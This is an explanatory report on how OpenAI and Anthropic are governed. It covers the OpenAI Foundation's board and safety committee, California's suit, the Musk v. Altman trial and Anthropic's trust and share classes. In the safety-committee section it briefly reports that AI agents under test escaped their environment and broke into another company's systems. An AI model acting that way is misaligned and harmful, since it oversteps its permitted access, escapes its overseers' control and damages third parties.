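In July 2026, OpenAI increased the overlap between the company's board and the OpenAI Foundation's by appointing two bank heads, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). On 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation then named Paul Christiano to its own board only. He also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

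Christiano is a serious choice. Until 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He then founded a non-profit to study it, and later evaluated AI models for the US government. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He plans to stay in his government post, where he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

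His appointment met Delaware's condition, which required "at least two directors" who did not serve on the company's board. California's wording is stricter, requiring "at least one current NFP director", besides the safety committee's chair, to sit only on the charity's board. Read literally, this required someone already a director in October 2025 to leave the company's board, and nobody did. Most readers think the purpose was to secure a second separate director, and even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review from October 2026, counts the term as met. But following the literal wording would have reduced the number of people serving on both boards, which instead rose from seven to nine.

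Not For Private Gain listed the directors' business ties shortly before Christiano joined:

| Foundation director | On the company's board | Business tie listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Yes | Runs OpenAI; has invested in its partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer |
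| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Yes | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | Yes | None |
| Zico Kolter | No, observer | None |
| Paul Christiano | No, observer | Appointed after the list |

A majority of the Foundation's board is six votes. If Kolter and Christiano wanted to replace the company's directors, they would have to persuade four people who are also directors of the company.

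One defence of the overlap is that an organisation that owns another often puts its own people on the other's board, so that they know what is going on and can act quickly. On this view, the charity has no separate company board to fight, because its directors already run OpenAI Group. The argument is good as long as those directors put the mission first when doing so costs the company money. They attend yearly training on their duties to each board, but the company's chief compliance officer helps to give it.

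Some of the business ties are more worrying than others. The head of a bank that buys OpenAI's services wants them to be good and cheap, but doesn't necessarily want OpenAI to take risks. Running Quora did not stop D'Angelo from voting to dismiss Altman. Investments in suppliers are a more serious problem, because OpenAI's spending can directly enrich its own directors. The *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, signed about two months after the agreement with California, when Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras.

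California's agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, with no interest "that could compromise their judgment". The board itself decides which directors meet this test. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board can easily find a majority it considers independent. Route Fifty reports that OpenAI did not answer a request for details of how it would preserve the Foundation's independence.

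### The safety committee at work

Weissman, a critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the charity's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. His claim was too strong even then, since the board had tried to impose them in 2023, although it failed.

Kolter gave better evidence in May 2026, when he testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more data had also delayed releases on many other occasions, and that the company had never resisted. Kolter was under oath and had no obvious reason to invent the delays. But he was describing his own committee's work, and nobody has disclosed which models it delayed, for how long or why. A week's wait for a test result would do the company little harm. The committee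 has yet to show publicly that it can make OpenAI give up something its leaders badly want.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but OpenAI had not released these models. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have examined the testing, but OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew of any problems beforehand. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

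Part-time directors are unlikely to notice such problems without help. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the charity had any staff overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March and, according to Inside Philanthropy, still had no executive director in mid-2026. Asked at the trial whether the charity employed anyone on AI safety research, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

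Taylor is right that a charity does not need its own laboratory. But somebody has to check the company's work, and as he describes it, the company would largely be checking itself. The Foundation could change this without raising any money, because the company must lend it staff for free. But they would expect to return to the company, so the Foundation would do better to hire some staff of its own.

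### Grants and dependence

In December 2025 the Foundation made its first large round of grants, giving $40.5 million to more than 200 non-profits working on subjects such as civic engagement and job training. That is about 0.16% of the $25 billion it had announced in October. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 it promised more for health research and for reducing AI's effects on jobs and on children's mental health. The OpenAI Foundation said its goal was to spend "at least $1 billion over the next year". At $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion.

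The OpenAI Foundation chose Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, to lead its work on protecting society against AI's risks, and Jacob Trefethen, who has long made grants for science, to lead its work on disease. In September it announced projects on public health data and on AI forecasts for small farmers.

Despite its name, the Foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that most large American foundations must pay out 5% of their assets each year. On the $167 billion it reported for the end of 2025, 5% would be about $8.4 billion. Taylor defended the recapitalization by saying that the money would arrive before AGI, and Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have AGI internally by the end of the year. If the Foundation's directors believe him, they should spend faster, although a new organisation that spent $8.4 billion in its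 first year would probably waste a lot of it.

Critics also say the charity depends on the company in choosing what to fund. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, asked The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the charity was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Catherine Bracy of the non-profit TechEquity said that however much it spends, it is "a glorified corporate social responsibility program". Others compare it with Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which also controls a very profitable company but has a fully independent board and a long record of large, predictable grants.

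One case partly supports the charge. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, an organisation that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft seem to have paid for their partnerships from company funds. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have done the same, the charity saved money for the company's other shareholders, who own more than three quarters of it.

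The evidence on how the charity treats its critics is mixed. During Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had campaigned against its plans, demanding their internal messages and looking for ties to Musk. Yet PICO California, a member of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, received $450,000 with no special limits on its campaigning, and its director said it would keep pressing the Foundation.

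### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation as the first defendant and OpenAI Group as the second. It accuses them together of misleading the public about their safeguards and of endangering the public by testing models without proper supervision when they knew the models were dangerous.

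The two laws cited on its first page are California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances. Neither is charity law, and the opening paragraphs do not mention the 2025 agreement. California can therefore win on these grounds without proving that OpenAI broke a promise it made in 2025. Bonta had practical reasons to choose this course. The agreement sets no penalty for a breach, and to enforce its safety rule he would probably have to prove that the directors had thought about money.

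Bonta's accusations still relate closely to the 2025 terms. The complaint describes a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If OpenAI Group's directors made safety decisions with those priorities, they broke the rule to consider only the mission. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, although it had promised his office "timely information about its operations". No court has ruled on these accusations. Bonta reserved all his rights in 2025, so he could still bring a claim under the agreement.

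The Foundation could respond to the suit by saying that the company was responsible for the tests, but that would make it harder to argue that it controls the company. If it says that it supervised the testing, it will have to explain what its safety committee knew. Any penalty it pays would come out of charitable assets, which Bonta's office is responsible for protecting, so a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models would serve the public better than a large fine on the Foundation.

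## What did Musk v. Altman decide, and what did it leave open?

On 18 May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims the same day. Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust. The case therefore produced no court ruling on OpenAI's conversion, which the attorneys general had settled by agreement.

Musk first sued in a San Francisco state court on 29 February 2024, as Local News Matters reported. He withdrew that case in June without explanation and sued again in federal court on 5 August.

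### The three claims and what Musk wanted

Musk's main claim, against Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation, was breach of charitable trust. He had to show that his gifts came with a specific charitable purpose and that the defendants had departed from it. A gift to a hospital, for example, creates a trust if it is made to support medical research, but not if it is made for the hospital's general purposes. Musk said he had given his roughly $38 million on the conditions that OpenAI remain a non-profit and make its technology open source. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that the money came without conditions, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

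The second claim, unjust enrichment, was against the same three defendants and OpenAI Group. It required Musk to prove that they had received a benefit and unjustly kept it at his expense. Brockman's $30 billion stake was the most striking example of such a benefit, but Musk would have had to show how much of it came at his expense and not from investors' money or Brockman's own work.

Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He had to prove that a breach occurred, that Microsoft actually knew of it and that it gave substantial help. His best document was a 2018 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of the plans for a commercial venture that Altman had described to Microsoft. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* records that Scott could not imagine the donors had funded an open effort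 so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott was guessing what the donors would want, which does not show that he knew of any binding terms. Microsoft's lawyers told The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that the company's checks before investing had found no conditions on Musk's gifts.

Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's charity. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit company dismantled. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what Musk gave. Any payment from OpenAI Group would have lowered the value of the charity's shares in that company.

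Even a victory for Musk might not have undone the conversion. He added the demands for Altman's resignation and a restructuring shortly before the trial, according to Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026). Days later, the judge doubted that she had the authority to grant what he was asking for, according to Atkins's *'Constantly Shifting'* (2026).

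### The rulings before the trial

In December 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the conversion until a trial. Gonzalez Rogers refused it in March 2025. She rejected two competition-law arguments, one about OpenAI discouraging its investors from backing rivals and the other about people linked to Microsoft sitting on OpenAI's board. She called Musk's chances on the charitable trust claim a toss-up, which was not enough for an injunction. She also saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

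But she also wrote that if the gifts had created a trust, "the balance of equities would certainly tip toward plaintiffs", meaning that letting an unlawful conversion go ahead would do more harm than delaying a lawful one. She offered an early trial because of the public interest at stake. Meyer reported that Michael Dorff, the UCLA law professor, called the ruling "a big win" for Musk, partly because directors who completed a conversion that a court later found illegal might be personally liable.

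Two months later OpenAI dropped its plan to end the charity's control. It credited civic leaders and the attorneys general for the decision, but the prospect of a trial must have made the plan riskier for its directors. So although Musk lost the motion, it may have affected OpenAI more than any other part of his suit.

In October 2025 OpenAI asked the judge to reject the claims without a trial, arguing that Musk had no right to sue and that there was no trust to enforce. She refused in January 2026, holding that a donor may sue to enforce the terms of his own gift. Musk did not lose this right, she held, by giving through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, in which a financial firm legally owns the money and the donor recommends where it should go. She wrote that a contrary ruling would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. Other courts do not have to follow this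 ruling, but it is probably the most useful part of the case for future donors.

She left a jury to decide whether Musk had attached his two terms and when he discovered the alleged wrong. She also let the claim that Microsoft aided a breach go to trial.

Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). Brockman's journal was most directly relevant to these claims. They would have been hard to prove, because Musk would have had to show that he relied on the false statements, and he had given most of his money before Altman and Brockman made their assurances in late 2017.

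### What the witnesses said

The trial began in Oakland at the end of April 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that the defendants "stole a charity". He compared the company to a museum gift shop that had taken over the museum and was selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Molo argued that OpenAI had moved its staff and technology into the company in 2019, leaving the charity a shell, and that after Microsoft's $10 billion deal in 2023 it had also given up on openness and safety to enrich investors and insiders.

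OpenAI answered that donations alone could not pay for its mission. It said Musk had known this, had wanted a for-profit company under his own control, and had sued only after OpenAI succeeded without him and he had started a competitor. Altman testified that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a non-profit forever, and that Musk had abandoned the project and left it in a very difficult position.

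No contract or other decisive document settled what the founders had promised. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported the judge saying that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, said afterwards that only Musk had testified to false promises by Altman and Brockman, and that every other witness who spoke about it contradicted him, including those Musk had called. Savitt is not neutral, and the emails show that Altman and Brockman reassured Musk in 2017 about keeping the non-profit structure.

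Those reassurances help Musk less than they seem to. Altman's statement that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit is not clearly a promise never to move its work into a company. Musk paid only rent after that statement, so it could not have set the terms of his earlier quarterly gifts. He needed terms from 2015 and 2016 for those gifts. The certificate of incorporation forbade private gain, but it promised open source only "when applicable".

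Musk's lawyers spent much of the trial attacking Altman's honesty, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Nears an Ego-Driven End* (2026) described. They called Toner and McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Altman had deceived senior colleagues and was "creating chaos". But she acknowledged that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

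This testimony is a good reason to be careful about Altman's word, and it supports what Sutskever and Amodei had separately written about him. It is weak evidence of what he promised Musk six years earlier, and even weaker evidence of what Musk himself knew, which was the issue that decided the case.

### How the time limit worked

A time limit for suing normally starts when the wrong is complete. Under California's discovery rule, it can start later, when the person suing learns of the wrong or has good reason to suspect it. The cut-off date for each claim comes from counting back from the day Musk filed it, and the jurors had to decide what he knew, or should have known, before then. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates:

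| Claim | Defendants | Time limit | Too late if Musk knew, or should have known, before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | Altman, Brockman, the Foundation and OpenAI Group | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding the breach | Microsoft | Three years | 14 November 2021 |

The date for Microsoft is later because Musk added it to the case in November 2024.

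The defence had evidence from well before all three dates. Musk had suspected a swindle in 2017, Altman had sent him drafts of the new company's terms and announcement, and Microsoft's first investment in 2019 was public. In September 2020, after Microsoft got an exclusive licence to GPT-3, Musk tweeted that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen ended his closing argument by telling the jurors to remember the tweet.

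Musk replied that Altman and Brockman had calmed his suspicions, and that OpenAI had changed so gradually that he could not see how far it had gone until 2023. In March 2019, Altman wrote to him that investors were clear "they should never expect a profit". The judge had also found no evidence that Altman gave Musk the details of the profit caps or of the transfer of technology. Musk argued that the breach was complete only with Microsoft's $10 billion deal, which his side said removed the caps.

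The 2023 deal seriously weakened the cap on what Microsoft could collect, but did not remove it. According to the judge's order, Microsoft could collect up to $60 billion on its new investment, and this ceiling was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. The order thus confirms the reported increase for Microsoft's largest investment. After ten increases the ceiling would have been about $370 billion. Musk could reasonably call this a new injury to the charity, but Microsoft's 2019 deal had already allowed it $20 billion on an investment of $1 billion, a much higher multiple.

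The reassurances also came too early to explain his delay. They might excuse Musk for doing nothing in 2018 or 2019, but in September 2020 he posted publicly that Microsoft had captured the charity. That belief gave him good reason to ask what had happened to his donations, and he could easily have asked because his associate Zilis sat on OpenAI's board. If the three years had started with his post, they would have ended in September 2023, five months before his first lawsuit. On this evidence, the jury's answer was reasonable.

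### The verdict

The jury was advisory, so its answers did not bind the judge. *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* (Berg, 2026) reports that Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to this in April. They also agreed to deal with remedies separately, after the jury had considered liability.

The verdict form had eight questions, starting with the time limits, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both the trust claim and the unjust enrichment claim too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding as her own, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

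Chakraborty explains in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* that because both answers were yes, the jurors had to skip the rest of the form. They did not decide whether a trust existed, whether anyone breached it or whether Microsoft helped. Some reports said the jury separately found that the claim against Microsoft was filed too late, but by Chakraborty's account it never reached that claim.

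Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also said the judge had used the jury as a "fig leaf". That complaint is weak, because he had agreed to the advisory jury and the judge had twice refused to throw his case out for lateness before hearing the evidence. The commentary *Elon Musk said Sam Altman ‘stole’ a non-profit* (2026) argues that time limits also have a purpose, because people make expensive decisions on the understanding that what they are doing is allowed. Investors had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by the time Musk sued.

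But Musk is right that nobody ruled on his main accusation. Savitt told reporters the jurors had found that Musk's stories were not facts, and that OpenAI was a mission-driven non-profit, which is much more than they wrote on the verdict form. The jurors could have believed that OpenAI breached a trust in 2019 and still given the same answers.

### The appeal

Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. But a party must usually wait to appeal until the trial court has finished the whole case. Musk and xAI still had claims against OpenAI under competition and advertising law, and OpenAI had counterclaims against them. The American Lawyer reported that by 22 May Musk had asked the judge to let him appeal early and OpenAI had opposed the request. If the judge refuses, he could have a long wait, because in 2025 she thought the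 whole case was unlikely to be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028.

On 1 July she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate between the two sides. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her order as covering "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment". That wording may include the charitable trust claim, in which case a settlement could end the appeal. The Ninth Circuit does not seem to have ruled on the verdict since.

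Musk would have difficulty winning an appeal by arguing that the jury misread the evidence, because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge hinted at this after the verdict. Musk would probably do better to challenge the jury instructions, which required jurors to consider whether he should have known before August 2021 that OpenAI was launching a for-profit affiliate. If launching one was lawful, he could argue that knowing about it should not start the time limit for suing over a later, unlawful change.

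A reversal would probably send the case back to Oakland without establishing that OpenAI had breached a trust. A court there would have to decide everything the jury skipped before considering remedies that the judge doubts she can grant. A reversal could still hurt OpenAI, which plans to list its shares in 2027 and would have to warn buyers about a claim for up to $150 billion.

### Musk's motives and the merits

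Musk had an obvious interest in winning. He launched xAI in 2023 as a for-profit competitor, and he admitted at the trial that xAI had "partly" trained its models on the output of OpenAI's. He and his companies have also pursued OpenAI in other cases. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's accusation that OpenAI had stolen trade secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Katz's *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (2026) reports that in September two of his companies settled their competition claims against Apple but continued the case against OpenAI.

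Musk's request that the money go to the charity rather than to himself does not show that he was disinterested. A judgment that took $150 billion from OpenAI and removed its chief executive would have helped his company xAI, whoever received the money. That interest and his 2017 demand for control of the proposed company make him a poor witness to what OpenAI would have looked like had it stayed faithful to its mission.

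Musk's conduct doesn't affect whether his gifts created a trust or where the charity's assets went. It was legally relevant mainly to two defences that the jury never reached, laches and unclean hands. Laches bars a claim if the claimant's unreasonable delay has harmed the other side, and unclean hands bars it if the claimant behaved badly in the matter he is suing over. If OpenAI had won on unclean hands, the charity would have gone without compensation because of a donor's behaviour.

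Most legal analysts thought Musk's case was weak, according to an analysis from the trial's first week that Goldman quotes. The weakest part of the case was the claim that Musk had been promised OpenAI would never become a business, because he had helped plan one. A better criticism of the conversion is that private investors and employees received value that belonged to the public. This criticism does not depend on any promise to Musk, and it is mainly for the attorneys general to pursue. They were not parties to his case, and the jury did not consider what they knew or when.

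## Did Anthropic avoid the problem by never being a charity?

Anthropic has never been a charity, so it has never had to ask an attorney general to accept a conversion. Its founders set it up in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, and its investors owned shares from the start. Nobody can therefore argue that Anthropic underpaid a charity for its assets. But the founders still faced the harder problem of holding a very valuable company to its purpose, and no public official has the job of enforcing that purpose.

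### A company from the first day

A charity must keep using its property for its purpose, while a company's shareholders can agree to change their rights. Anthropic did this in 2026 by creating a share that gives its seven co-founders a majority of the general shareholder vote. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and the new votes were meant to protect them from outside shareholders. A charity that held this voting power could not have given it to the founders without payment.

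Anthropic acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that being a public benefit corporation does not make a company's directors answer to the public. To address this, it created "a different kind of stockholder", one with no money at stake.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, lawyers and scholars from Yale and Harvard helped to redesign it as a trust. Anthropic then gave the trust a special class of shares, Class T, with the right to elect directors. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two and then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Each step depended on the passage of time or the money Anthropic had raised, and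 Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years.

Anthropic wanted time to correct an experimental design, and it thought a young company works best with few people to satisfy. These are sensible reasons for going slowly, but the delay also left the founders and investors in charge during the years when Anthropic chose its strategy and business partners.

The trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries. Its trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance its shareholders' interests against those of the public. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Zinner reports that trustees now choose new trustees by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

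The trustees must tell the nominating committee of Anthropic's board before they appoint anyone. Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on that committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, she can sit on it because the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from the stock exchange's rule that such committees be independent. She therefore hears about each new trustee in advance, though Zinner mentions no right to object.

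The trust gained the right to elect four of seven directors in February 2026. On 14 April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston recounts. Five weeks later Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, resigned. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), and the trust had still not filled Kreps's seat on 7 October.

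The trust's appointees could therefore outvote the other directors for only 38 days of that period. Finding a good director may take months, but trustees who expected a conflict with management would probably have hurried.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. That seems too strong, because by Anthropic's own description the trust gets only advance notice of certain major actions. Two of these, according to loops, are handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Trustees who objected would have to persuade their directors to vote against the plan, or replace those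 directors.

### The five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, divides the company's shares into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
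| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The general vote covers most matters that shareholders decide, including the three board seats that the trust does not fill. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company, by Zinner's figures, but have no general vote.

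The co-founders hold the Class F share as a group, so four of the seven can direct all of its votes. According to Lichtenberg, the share disappears if fewer than three co-founders remain in the group for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer of Class A shares could compete for only about a third of the seats in any year. The trust would still choose most of the directors.

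### Who would decide a merger, a board seat or a change to the trust?

If another company offered to buy Anthropic, the trust's four directors could stop the sale by voting together, because Delaware law generally requires the board to approve a merger before the shareholders vote on it. If the board approved, the founders' 50.1% would decide the shareholder vote, even if every Class A share were voted against them.

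The public can affect the result only if the founders can't reach a majority among themselves. The Class F votes are then split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If Class A holders favour the merger by 60% to 40%, the founders' 50.1% of the vote is divided into 30.06 points for and 20.04 against, and the merger passes by 60% to 40%.

The founders' share also controls the three general board seats, two of which Dario and Daniela Amodei hold. The trust fills the other four, but Zinner notes that one of these requires an additional approval. If someone withheld that approval to keep the seat empty, the board would again have three directors chosen by the trust and three others, as it did after Kreps resigned.

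A change to the trust's powers is harder to trace. When Anthropic first described the trust, it expected most changes to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. It also described "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic gave no percentages.

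*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues from this provision that Anthropic has never shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. Anthropic's charter does not settle the matter. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examines an earlier version of the charter, and loops read the one in force just before the listing. Both found that nobody could convert the trust's shares without the trust's consent. Loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

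The listing seems to have moved this power towards people inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Public shareholders evidently can't overrule it alone, which protects the trust from the people most likely to want higher profits.

According to Popular AI, Anthropic employees' Class E shares let them vote on specified protections, and Mowshowitz infers that these include the trust's powers. Employees can therefore defend the trust against the founders, but they could also help the founders defeat it, much as OpenAI's staff helped Altman against the charity's board in 2023.

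### The listing and the promised gifts

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company initially sold about $81 billion of Class A shares to the public, and $26 billion of Class N shares to seven technology companies. Extra shares sold through the banks brought the total to nearly $120 billion, of which Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, was one of the seven buyers and now owns part of Anthropic too.

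No charity was entitled to any of Anthropic's new value, but the company and its founders promised some of it to the public. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Each owns about 240 million shares, which were worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. If all seven keep the pledge, they will give away shares worth about $112 billion at that price.

Anthropic has also set aside roughly 5% of its stock for a Public Benefit Fund, which holds 846.8 million Class N shares, according to Lichtenberg. At $83 a share, they were worth about $70 billion. The fund's purpose is broad: Bilanz reports that it may give to non-profits or support Anthropic's mission in other ways.

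The fund and the founders' gifts would together amount to about 13% of Anthropic, while the OpenAI Foundation holds about 21% of OpenAI Group. Charity law already binds the Foundation's shares to its purpose, but Anthropic's founders can choose when to give and to whom.

The founders will not lose control of Anthropic by giving away their shares. They own about 10% of the company now and would own about 2% after giving away 80% of their shares, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the general vote. This gives them one less reason to delay giving. They would also bear only about 2% of any loss their decisions caused to shareholders. That could make them more willing to give up profit for safety, or more careless, and the rules would protect them in either case.

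### The critics' case and Anthropic's answers

Anthropic's critics think its leaders make important promises in a form that nobody can enforce. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed after talks with Amodei that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which the company itself described as advancing that frontier. Some employees said the commitment had never been an explicit policy. Because nothing was in writing, outsiders can't tell whether Amodei broke a promise or Moskovitz misunderstood him, and the trustees had nothing to enforce in either case.

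The Responsible Scaling Policy is a written commitment in which Anthropic sets its own rules for the safeguards it needs before it trains or releases more capable models. Critics object that Anthropic removed a commitment to plan for pauses in development and weakened its protections against theft by insiders. It also dropped a promise to define the next level of danger before training models at the current level. That promise was meant to stop Anthropic from writing the rules for a dangerous model after building it, when it would be under pressure to make the rules fit the model.

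Rules written in advance about a new technology will sometimes be wrong and need changing. The critics' better point is that Anthropic loosened several rules without openly saying so. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the filing, Anthropic thinks slowing down is worthwhile only if the whole industry does it. A company that fears less careful rivals can defend that position, but it makes a promise to pause alone worth very little.

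Critics also accuse Anthropic of working against strong regulation while claiming to support it. In 2024 it lobbied for changes to SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models, and opposed letting the state act before any harm had occurred. Anthropic later told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and in 2025 it endorsed a milder California law, SB 53. This record is consistent with Anthropic wanting regulation on terms it found acceptable, and does not support its harsher critics' suggestion that it wanted none.

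Investors may influence Anthropic without having votes. When it considered taking money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, Amodei conceded that the hope of further investment could give such investors "some soft power". He proposed to take what money he could without conditions and to refuse any conditions the investors asked for.

Anthropic may find it harder to hold firm with suppliers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Anthropic also owes about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the twelve months from 30 September 2026, out of roughly $900 billion in longer commitments, nearly all for computers and data centres. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier had used its contract to pressure Anthropic. But suppliers would not need to, because directors who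 wanted to delay a profitable model for six months would know that Anthropic still had to pay its bills.

The trust has never publicly opposed management in a serious dispute, so nobody knows how its trustees would behave in one. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, who calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier also found no explicit rule in the filing that the board must decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. OpenAI's safety committee at least has a written right to stop a release.

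Of the original five trustees, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, remains. Paul Christiano, who of the five had worked most directly on alignment, left and has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In October 2026 one of the five seats was empty, and the trustees besides Shah were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

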